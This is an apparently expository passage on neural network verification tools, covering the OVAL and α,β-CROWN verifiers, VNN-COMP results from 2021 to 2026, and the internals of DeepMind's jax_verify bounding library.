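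The largest gains came on false properties. For a true property, the verifier has to prove every subproblem, so changing their order saves little. The first-come, first-served baseline is also weaker than some existing practice, since BaBSR and BaDNB start with the subproblems that have the lowest bounds. α,β-CROWN runs an adversarial attack before it starts branching, so branching only has to find the counterexamples that the attack missed.

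## The OVAL verifier and the verification competitions from 2020 to 2026

Two programs combine most of the methods described so far. The Oxford researchers collected their methods in oval-bab, which most papers call OVAL, and the CROWN researchers built α,β-CROWN. Both entered the 2021 competition, where α,β-CROWN won and OVAL shared third place. The official reports for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026 all list α,β-CROWN as the winner and do not include OVAL among the entrants.

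### What the oval-bab code contains

The OVAL research group wrote oval-bab in PyTorch as a set of interchangeable parts. Its bounding methods cover nearly the whole range from interval arithmetic to an exact LP.

| Relaxation | Methods in oval-bab |
|---|---|
| Intervals | interval arithmetic |
| Triangle, one backward pass | CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method |
| Triangle, optimised multipliers | the 2018 DeepMind dual, Lagrangian decomposition, beta-CROWN |
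| Triangle, exact optimum | Gurobi |
| Anderson and colleagues' tighter relaxation | Active Set, Saddle Point, Gurobi with cutting planes |

All of these methods share one interface. A user can supply intermediate bounds and ask only for a bound on the output, or have the program bound every layer, using each layer's bounds to compute the next. This makes it easy to take the intermediate bounds from CROWN and the final bound from Active Set, or to switch methods during the search with the stratified bounding rule. Gurobi is optional, and the group notes that the dual algorithms outperform it on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons.

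A shared interface also lets users compare methods such as beta-CROWN and Lagrangian decomposition on one machine, with the same splits and intermediate bounds. The published papers mostly lack such comparisons.

For branching, the code can split the input range, use BaBSR's score or use FSB. It does not include the graph neural networks that the same group trained to choose splits. To look for counterexamples, it uses MI-FGSM, an attack that repeatedly moves every input by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of a running average of gradients. Averaging makes the attack less likely to get stuck than following only the latest gradient. The group adapted the attack to general properties, so it can search for violations other than misclassified images.

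The code's main restriction is that the network must be a single chain of linear layers and ReLUs, with some reshaping and scaling in between. Residual networks do not fit this form, and OVAL lost many points in 2021 as a result.

### From the 2020 entry to the 2021 entry

OVAL's 2020 entry computed its bounds with Lagrangian decomposition and chose its splits with Lu and Kumar's graph neural network. The OVAL team, which by 2021 consisted of Alessandro De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and M. Pawan Kumar, described that year's entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). It replaced Lagrangian decomposition with beta-CROWN for most subproblems and switched to Active Set for harder properties. FSB replaced the graph neural network for choosing which neurons to split, and the verifier split the input range instead when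 the network had few inputs.

The beta-CROWN preprint appeared in March 2021, and teams submitted their tools by the end of June. Within about three months, Oxford's OVAL team had replaced its own Lagrangian decomposition with beta-CROWN, a rival team's bounding method. This is stronger evidence for beta-CROWN than a comparison by its developers, since the OVAL team had good reason to keep its own method if it worked as well.

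The reason for dropping the graph neural network is less clear. FSB had beaten it in the group's own tests. FSB also needs no training data, which helps in a competition with many different networks, some of which the team sees only a few weeks before the deadline.

The two groups borrowed from each other. Wang and colleagues used FSB to choose splits in beta-CROWN, which they tested on the three CIFAR-10 networks and the properties that the Oxford group had assembled. In their 2021 and 2022 descriptions of the verifier, α,β-CROWN's developers also cite the 2018 Oxford and DeepMind paper as their source for branch and bound.

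### How the competition works

VNN-COMP began in 2020 as a friendly event with no winner. Brix and colleagues report that eight teams took part, each on its own hardware, with 4 to 40 CPUs and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the running times were not comparable.

The organisers have run the tools themselves since 2021, on rented machines of roughly equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with a graphics processor and one with more CPU cores. A benchmark is a set of related problems whose time limits can total at most six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, the others score in proportion to their points, and each tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

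In 2021, a correct answer earned 10 points, or only 1 if a simple attack could find the counterexample. A wrong answer lost 100 points. The fastest tool on each problem got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1. Tools did not have to submit their counterexamples, so when two tools disagreed, the organisers had to use the other tools' answers to work out which was wrong. Since 2022, a tool that claims a violation has had to produce the input that causes it. By 2024, the organisers had also removed the speed bonus and raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 150 points.

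### Results by year

Bak and colleagues give two versions of the 2021 scores, because the ranking of OVAL and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, depended on how the organisers corrected for startup time. With one correction per tool, OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1. With separate corrections for runs with and without a graphics processor, OVAL had 581.8 and ERAN had 643.4. The organisers awarded both tools third place.

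In 2022, α,β-CROWN finished well ahead of MN-BaB, the ETH verifier with multi-neuron cuts (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). It also came first in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives the main-track scores, using the second version for 2021.

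| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN (779.7) | VeriNet (705.0) | ERAN (643.4) and OVAL (581.8) |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN (1,274.9) | MN-BaB (1,017.5) | VeriNet (892.4) |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN (1,566.9) | NeuralSAT (1,430.2) | PyRAT (1,228.4) |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN (2,344.0) | Vibecheck (2,278.6) | PyRAT (1,813.6) |

Total scores rise mainly because there are more benchmarks, so they are not comparable across years. The runner-up's score as a share of the winner's is more meaningful, and it was 80% in 2022 and 97% in 2026.

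### Why OVAL finished behind a tool with the same bounds

In 2021, OVAL and α,β-CROWN both relied on beta-CROWN but finished almost 200 points apart. The scores for each benchmark show where the difference came from.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | OVAL |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 90.7 | 93.9 |
| cifar10_resnet | 100 | no entry |
| eran | 100 | 36.9 |
| marabou-cifar10 | 100 | 97.8 |
| mnistfc | 100 | 87.6 |
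| nn4sys | 100 | 67.1 |
| oval21 | 89.0 | 100 |
| verivital | 100 | 98.6 |

Two benchmarks account for more than four fifths of the gap. Half of the gap is the 100 points for cifar10_resnet, because OVAL could not read its residual networks. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark to encourage other developers to support more kinds of network. Another 63 points come from eran, where half of the problems used a sigmoid network. OVAL handled only ReLU and pooling layers, so it could solve at most the other half.

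On mnistfc, α,β-CROWN proved 49 properties and OVAL proved 37. α,β-CROWN used Gurobi on this benchmark to tighten intermediate bounds by mixed-integer programming, while OVAL was the only GPU-based tool that used no external solver. That difference may well explain part of the gap, but the report includes no run of α,β-CROWN without Gurobi to test this.

OVAL found counterexamples about as well as any other tool. It refuted 175 properties over all the benchmarks, against 177 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for either tool. OVAL also had the highest score on cifar2020, a set of convolutional networks that the organisers ran but did not count towards the overall result. It solved 187 of these problems, against 190 for α,β-CROWN, but was usually faster.

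The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence against OVAL's algorithms. OVAL's developers had designed it for convolutional ReLU networks, and on those it performed about as well as the winner, α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN won because it worked on more kinds of network and could fall back on more methods.

### The oval21 benchmark

OVAL's team also contributed a benchmark, oval21, which remained in the competition after OVAL was no longer entered. It consists of 30 robustness properties, ten for each of the base, wide and deep CIFAR-10 networks. Each property has a time limit of 720 seconds, which adds up to exactly the six hours allowed.

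Most robustness benchmarks use the same perturbation radius ε for every image. Some properties are then so easy that every verifier proves them, and others so hard that none does. The OVAL team instead chose a radius for each image in three steps:

1. Search for the largest ε at which the MI-FGSM attack still fails.
2. Search for the smallest ε at which bounds from the triangle relaxation fail to prove robustness.
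3. Take the smaller and the larger of these two numbers, and set ε two thirds of the way from the smaller to the larger.

If the bounds first fail at 3/255 and the attack fails up to 9/255, the radius is set to 7/255. At that radius, the attack finds no counterexample and the bounds can't prove robustness, so the verifier has to branch. The team used bounds from α-CROWN, the other group's method, so the difficulty of the Oxford benchmark depends partly on that method.

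In 2021, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each proved 12 of the properties and refuted 2. OVAL placed first on the benchmark only because it was faster, earning 24 bonus points to α,β-CROWN's 6. Zhang and colleagues later gave the highest number of proofs that year as 11, one fewer than in the official results.

The results improved sharply in 2022. Müller and colleagues list 25 proofs and one counterexample for α,β-CROWN, which now added cuts from CPLEX. MN-BaB had 19 proofs and VeriNet had 17. The cuts may not account for all of α,β-CROWN's increase from 14 to 26 solved problems, because the organisers required new random images each year. VeriNet also improved without these cuts, from 11 proofs to 17, although it had moved to a graphics processor. The controlled comparison in the GCP-CROWN paper remains better evidence of the cuts' effect.

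The benchmark is not among those of 2025 or 2026. With 26 of its 30 problems solved, it could do little more to distinguish the best tools. Researchers kept using the Oxford networks in papers, where a fixed set of problems makes it easier to compare new results with old ones.

### How α,β-CROWN grew

α,β-CROWN takes its name from two of its bounding methods, but it has always been more than that. The 2021 version combined α-CROWN and beta-CROWN with the auto_LiRPA library, and it also used Gurobi wherever mixed-integer programming was fast enough.

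The team has kept this design and added to it. It added GCP-CROWN's cuts in 2022, and the 2024 version included BICCOS, GenBaB and better methods for splitting the input range. In 2025, the team added Clip-and-Verify. According to the developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues, this more than halved the total running time on one kind of control problem, proving that a network keeps a system stable.

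The team's membership changed more than its code. In 2021, its members came from Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA. By 2026, they were all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, led by the student Xiangru Zhong and by Huan Zhang, who had been on the team from the start. This continuity probably matters for the ranking, since someone has to support each year's new benchmarks, file formats and rules. OVAL's three developers from 2021 had no such successors in the competition.

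α,β-CROWN still needs a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks, mostly those with small networks, where mixed-integer programming works well once the intermediate bounds are tight. On large networks, other methods have replaced LP solvers.

### What the leading tools of 2025 and 2026 run

Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the 2026 tools. The table below covers the four highest-ranked tools and Bright, a newer verifier that placed seventh. All five ran on machines with a graphics processor. A dash means the developers mention no such method, though the code may still include one.

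| Tool | Main source of bounds | Optimised multipliers | Search | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation | α and β | branch and bound | GCP-CROWN, BICCOS |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets | α-style slopes | branch and bound | – |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | – | branch and bound | – |
| NeuralSAT | abstraction, LP solver | – | SAT-style clause learning | learned clauses |
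| Bright | bound propagation | α and β | branch and bound | – |

**Vibecheck** is the most surprising entry. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak has written verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition. Vibecheck combines many known methods, including optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, within 3% of the 3,164 solved by α,β-CROWN, which a larger team had been improving since 2021. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck.

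**PyRAT**, from the French research institute CEA-List, works forward through the network, the opposite direction from CROWN. It starts with a zonotope that contains all the inputs and passes it through each layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it still contains every possible value. If the final shape lies entirely in the safe region, the property holds. PyRAT splits the input range on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. On a CPU, it also accounts for rounding errors, which few verifiers do.

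**NeuralSAT**, from George Mason University, descends from the SMT solvers that inspired Reluplex and Planet. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. When it finds that a combination of states cannot contain a counterexample, it records a clause that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. BICCOS does something similar with its cuts, so SMT and branch-and-bound verifiers have become more alike. NeuralSAT placed second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when the organisers marked 94 of its answers as incorrect or without a valid counterexample.

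**Bright**, from the University of Kent, is closest to α,β-CROWN in its methods. Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva wrote it in JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, and cite the α-CROWN and beta-CROWN papers for its bounds. It can also pass subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track.

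The organisers concluded in 2022, 2025 and 2026 that the best tools combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The winner fit this description each time, but the tools ranked below it fit less well. PyRAT reached the top three in 2024, 2025 and 2026 using zonotopes, and in 2024 and 2025 it ran on a machine without a GPU.

### What a ranking can show about one technique

A competition compares whole programs, and most of them combine many techniques. If α,β-CROWN beats PyRAT, the reason could be the multipliers, the cuts, the use of Gurobi, better support for unusual layers or more careful programming. In 2021, OVAL and another tool scored almost 200 points apart even though they used the same main bounding method.

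A tool's rank depends heavily on how many benchmarks it supports. Bright finished seventh with a score of 1,000.5, an average of 91 points on each of the 11 benchmarks it entered. PyRAT averaged about 76 over 24 benchmarks, and NeuralSAT about 78 over 22. Bright's developers probably entered the benchmarks that suited their tool, so these averages make it look better than it is. But seventh place is hardly evidence that its combination of α, β and branch and bound works badly. FastBATLLNN, a verifier for one special architecture, was an extreme case in 2022. It had the top score on the only benchmark it entered, which its own developer had proposed, and finished ninth of eleven.

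Tuning is another problem. Brix and colleagues note that many successful tools are portfolios of methods with many settings, and that teams may choose the settings separately for each benchmark. A high score therefore depends partly on how well the developers know their tool and how much time they spent on the test problems. Someone who applies the same tool to a new network may get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning, but this advantage does not count in a ranking of tuned tools.

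Machines of equal cost do not suit every method equally well. In 2021, the machine with a GPU had only 8 virtual CPU cores, compared with 48 on the alternative. ERAN needed both a CPU and a GPU, and its developers reported that one slowed down the other. In 2022, the organisers added a more balanced machine with 32 virtual cores and a newer GPU. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all still ran on machines without a GPU.

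Scoring rules can change the order too. On ACAS Xu in 2021, four tools each solved 185 of 186 problems, but their scores ranged from 90.7 to 100 because of the speed bonus. In 2025, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so they published two rankings, one allowing an error of one millionth. α,β-CROWN won both, but NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. SobolBox, a tool based on sampling, had 55 answers marked incorrect in one ranking and 437 in the other.

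Some benchmarks also depend on a particular verifier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the 2026 organisers, built a benchmark from networks trained to be easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994. He then chose 60 problems based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken, including 18 on which it had timed out. This is a sensible way to find problems that are hard for α,β-CROWN, but other problems might be hard for a different kind of verifier.

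SuperSimple, which Kaulen entered as a baseline, is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the 2026 results. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It has no branching, β or cuts. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Simple attacks are evidently enough for most false properties in the competition, but most proofs need something more. The comparison doesn't show how much branching and the other additions each contribute, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and could not handle all the networks.

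The choices of rival developers are often more informative about a single technique than the scores. OVAL's team adopted beta-CROWN in 2021, and Bright's developers implemented it again in a different programming framework, though neither team had a stake in the method's reputation. Lagrangian decomposition has no comparable record in the competition, since no developer of the five tools in the table above names it as a source of bounds.

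## The jax_verify library and the team after 2021

While the Oxford group collected its methods in OVAL, DeepMind released jax_verify, a library that combines DeepMind's bounding methods with those of other groups. It is written in JAX, the framework that Bright also uses. Analytics India Magazine reported that DeepMind introduced the library together with two new verification algorithms. These were probably SDP-FO and the non-convex reformulation, both from 2020. jax_verify mainly bounds the output of a given function, a more limited task than that of OVAL and α,β-CROWN, which try to prove or refute a given property.

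### One call, step by step

The user writes the network as an ordinary JAX function, gives a lower and an upper limit for each input, and chooses a method by name. According to the README of *jax_verify*, every method has the same form of call:

`output_bounds = jax_verify.interval_bound_propagation(network_fn, input_bounds)`

Replacing the method's name with `crown_bound_propagation` gives CROWN's bounds instead. The source code from DeepMind shows what happens inside the call. For the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic takes four steps:

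1. **Trace the function.** JAX runs the function on placeholder inputs and records each elementary operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a maximum.
2. **Simplify the record.** The library looks for known patterns. It recognises a maximum with zero as a ReLU, for example, and it can merge neighbouring linear operations into one.
3. **Apply a rule to each operation.** For a weighted sum, the rule computes the centre of the output range and its half-width. The inputs of z1 = 2·x1 + x2 have centre 0 and half-width 1, so z1 has centre 0 and half-width 2 + 1 = 3.
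4. **Return the last range.** Here f lies between −0.4 and 3.6.

If the function contains an operation without a rule, the program stops with an error. Skipping the operation instead could produce an invalid bound.

Merging linear operations can tighten the computed bounds. Suppose a function computes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, then returns a + b, which equals 2·x1. With inputs in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both a and b, and therefore [−4, 4] for their sum. If the library merges all three steps into one linear operation, it gets the exact range, [−2, 2]. DeepMind made merging optional because computing the combined weights may take longer.

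The library also has rules for multiplying two uncertain quantities, which Transformers do when they compute attention. It can handle a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, by splitting it into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product.

### The methods in the library

The README lists nine kinds of method, which range from very fast to exact.

| Method | How it bounds the output |
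|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | carries a range forward through each operation |
| Backward linear bounds | Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin and CROWN |
| Forward linear bounds | carry linear functions of the input forward through the network |
| CROWN-IBP | uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output |
| Planet | solves the triangle relaxation with an LP solver |
| MIP encoding | represents each ReLU exactly with a 0-or-1 variable |
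| Non-convex reformulation | searches the relaxation by gradient descent, then computes a dual bound |
| SDP-FO | bounds a quadratic dual function using eigenvalues |
| Functional Lagrangian | replaces the multipliers with functions |

Fast-Lin, CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the forward linear bounds come from the researchers who developed α,β-CROWN. DeepMind's library therefore drew on their work, as OVAL did when it adopted beta-CROWN.

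The list omits DeepMind's 2018 dual, Lagrangian decomposition, and branch and bound, though the source code contains parts of all three.

### The non-convex reformulation

The non-convex method comes from another 2020 paper by Bunel and others, *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*. It removes the constraints of a relaxation by describing every permitted point with numbers θ between 0 and 1. For an input, θ gives its position between the ends of its range. For an unstable ReLU, θ gives the position of h between the lower and upper edges of the triangle:

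h = low(z) + θ·(high(z) − low(z)).

A forward pass with any θ produces a point that satisfies the whole relaxation. To minimise f, the solver takes gradient steps and resets any θ that leaves the range from 0 to 1. But f is no longer convex in θ, because the layers multiply the θ values together.

In the two-neuron example, the solver starts with every θ at 0.5. This gives x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 0.75, h2 = 0.25 and f = 1.1. The relaxed minimum of −0.15 is at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1, as before.

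The search doesn't produce a valid lower bound by itself, so the solver evaluates a dual bound, using the gradients at its current point as multipliers. The code offers three duals for this.

The library's ready-made functions use a version called the Wolfe dual. It takes the slope of each ReLU's lower or upper edge at the current point and carries these slopes backward, much as CROWN does. In the example, this dual never gives a bound above −0.4, even when the search has found the exact minimum. At that minimum z1 is 0, where the lower edge has a corner. The slope is 0 on one side of the corner, which gives a bound of −0.4, and 1 on the other, which gives −2.4. At the corner itself, JAX uses the average slope, 0.5, which gives −0.9. None of these is the best slope, 0.25. Smooth activations avoid this problem because they have no corners.

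Another of the three duals is much closer to the earlier DeepMind and Oxford methods. It minimises over one variable at a time and, for an unstable ReLU, compares the values at l, 0 and u, as the 2018 dual does. Its multipliers are gradients, so they are consistent from one layer to the next, and the terms in h cancel. As the earlier section on Lagrangian decomposition showed, this consistency turns the 2018 dual into the decomposition. For a plain ReLU network, this dual therefore gives the same bound as the decomposition when both use the same multipliers.

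The example confirms this. If z1 is negative and θ is 0.5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, the gradients with respect to z1 and z2 are 0.25 and −0.5. These correspond to ρ = (−0.25, 0.5) in the decomposition, and the bound is −0.15. The solver can also search for such values by optimising θ directly for the dual bound.

DeepMind's comments on this dual mention neither earlier method, so the match is mathematical, with no documented borrowing. The comments in the sigmoid code do cite the supplement of the Lagrangian decomposition paper for the derivation of the sigmoid's relaxation. The library reuses that derivation for tanh.

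### SDP-FO

SDP-FO, short for first-order semidefinite programming, starts from a quadratic description of the network. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0 together describe a ReLU exactly. The method puts a multiplier on each condition and adds the results to the objective. The new objective contains products of different neurons, so the solver can no longer minimise over each variable separately.

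Instead, it bounds the whole quadratic function using the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. For example, with x1² + x1·x2 + x2² and both variables in [−1, 1], bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, because it ignores the relation between the variables. The eigenvalues of the function's matrix capture that relation. They are 0.5 and 1.5, both positive, so the function can never be negative, and its minimum is 0.

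If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the bound is that eigenvalue times the largest possible sum of squares of the variables. The solver adjusts the multipliers to improve this bound and resets any that leave their permitted range.

jax_verify's *SDP Verification* page explains that the solver uses the Lanczos algorithm to avoid a full eigenvalue computation at every step. Lanczos estimates the extreme eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, so the program doesn't need to store the matrix, which would have an entry for every pair of neurons. By default, the solver uses these estimates while it improves the multipliers, but computes exact eigenvalues when it evaluates the result. Exact values are safer for evaluation because Lanczos can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue and so produce a bound that is too high to be valid.

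SDP-FO runs 10,000 optimisation steps by default, and it was far slower than beta-CROWN in the comparison described earlier. Its code is largely independent of the rest of the library, and the developers encourage other projects to copy its directory and build on it.

### The functional Lagrangian

The functional Lagrangian, which the README credits to a 2021 paper by Berrada and others, replaces the ordinary penalty λ·(h − σ(z)) with λ(h) − λ(σ(z)), where λ can be any function. The new penalty is also zero when h = σ(z), as in every real run of the network, so the bound stays valid. A more flexible penalty can tighten the bound but may make the minimisation problems harder to solve.

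DeepMind's code allows linear, quadratic and neural network penalties. It also lets each layer use a different solver, which helps with properties that involve probabilities. In the supplied experiments, the hidden layers use a simple linear solver and the output layer uses one designed for the softmax.

One experiment tests networks whose weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers. It takes classifiers trained on MNIST digits, gives them images from EMNIST, a related dataset that includes letters, and bounds how confident they can become in a given class. The aim is to show that a network stays uncertain about images unlike those it was trained on. Most of the verifiers in this report assume fixed weights and check only which class has the highest score, so this experiment uses multipliers for a different purpose than α,β-CROWN does.

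### Optimised slopes and branching in the source code

The source code also contains a counterpart to α-CROWN that optimises a separate set of slopes for each bounded neuron. Wang and colleagues shared slopes among the neurons in a layer to save computation, so the library's version is more flexible but has more variables to optimise.

The library implements the single-neuron upper bound of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues to get tighter relaxations. It first finds each ReLU that follows a linear operation and links the two, then sorts the inputs to find the most useful inequality.

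The non-convex solver can also take a list of branching constraints. Each one specifies a neuron, a value and a side, so a split can be at any value, not only 0. The solver gives each constraint a multiplier that works like β in beta-CROWN.

The calculation is slower than beta-CROWN's, however, because the solver repeats the whole search over θ after every change to the branching multipliers. Beta-CROWN updates its slopes and split multipliers together, with one backward pass per step. The difference in speed could be decisive in a search with hundreds of thousands of subproblems.

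The source code also has a module for choosing branches, and another part can impose a branching decision as a fixed limit on a neuron. The library therefore implements more of branch and bound than its README suggests. These parts do not show that DeepMind had a competitive complete verifier, since jax_verify is not among the competition entrants discussed earlier.

### Comparison with auto_LiRPA

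The closest equivalent to jax_verify is auto_LiRPA, the PyTorch library on which α,β-CROWN is built. Both analyse a general computation, so users don't have to rewrite their network for the verifier. They differ mainly in how many kinds of method they offer and what developers built on them.

| | jax_verify | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | JAX | PyTorch |
| Main methods | bound propagation, LP, MIP, SDP and other duals | bound propagation with optimised slopes |
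| Verifiers using it in the 2026 competition | none named | α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple |
| Status | archived in October 2024 | in use in 2026 |

According to a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, auto_LiRPA handles convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, Transformers and general computation graphs. The library supports ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and pooling. It concentrates on one family of algorithms and leaves the branch-and-bound search to α,β-CROWN. jax_verify offers a wider choice of algorithms, which makes it useful for comparing methods on the same network.

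The yearly competition also gave the α,β-CROWN developers a reason to keep auto_LiRPA working. Konstantin Kaulen used the library for SuperSimple, which he intended partly to measure what people without specialist knowledge or large computers can verify. SuperSimple could be small because the maintained library already supplied CROWN and α-CROWN.

### Releases, archiving and users

PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, lists only one release of *jax_verify*, version 1.0. The uploader used Python 3.6.4 and packaging tools from 2020, which suggests that the release dates from about the end of that year.

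Development continued after that. The later source files have copyright notices from 2023, and one uses a feature introduced in Python 3.10. According to the README, users needed to copy the repository to get the latest version. Those who installed the package instead got the old release and may have missed the later work on branching and optimised slopes.

The repository's owners archived it on 21 October 2024. Users can still copy the code, but the project no longer accepts changes. This is a practical problem because the library reads JAX's internal record of a computation. Its code already contains special cases for different JAX versions, and future changes to JAX are likely to break more of it.

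Two entrants in the 2026 competition, Bright and Agate, used JAX. Ladner and colleagues print descriptions of all 13 tools, and none mentions jax_verify. Judging by its developers' description, Bright has only JAX in common with DeepMind's library. Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, combines a simple attack with interval arithmetic and splits the input range.

That is good evidence that the library had little direct role in the 2026 competition, but weaker evidence about its use in other research. A library of separate bounding methods may be more useful for experiments or for training networks than for a contest between complete verifiers.

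### Later work by the researchers

The library's source files list DeepMind, not the individual programmers, as the copyright holder, so they don't show which of the researchers maintained it up to 2023.

De Palma later combined branch and bound with certified training, which trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. The two methods complement each other because training needs a bound fast enough to compute at every step, and branch and bound can later prove properties that this bound leaves undecided.
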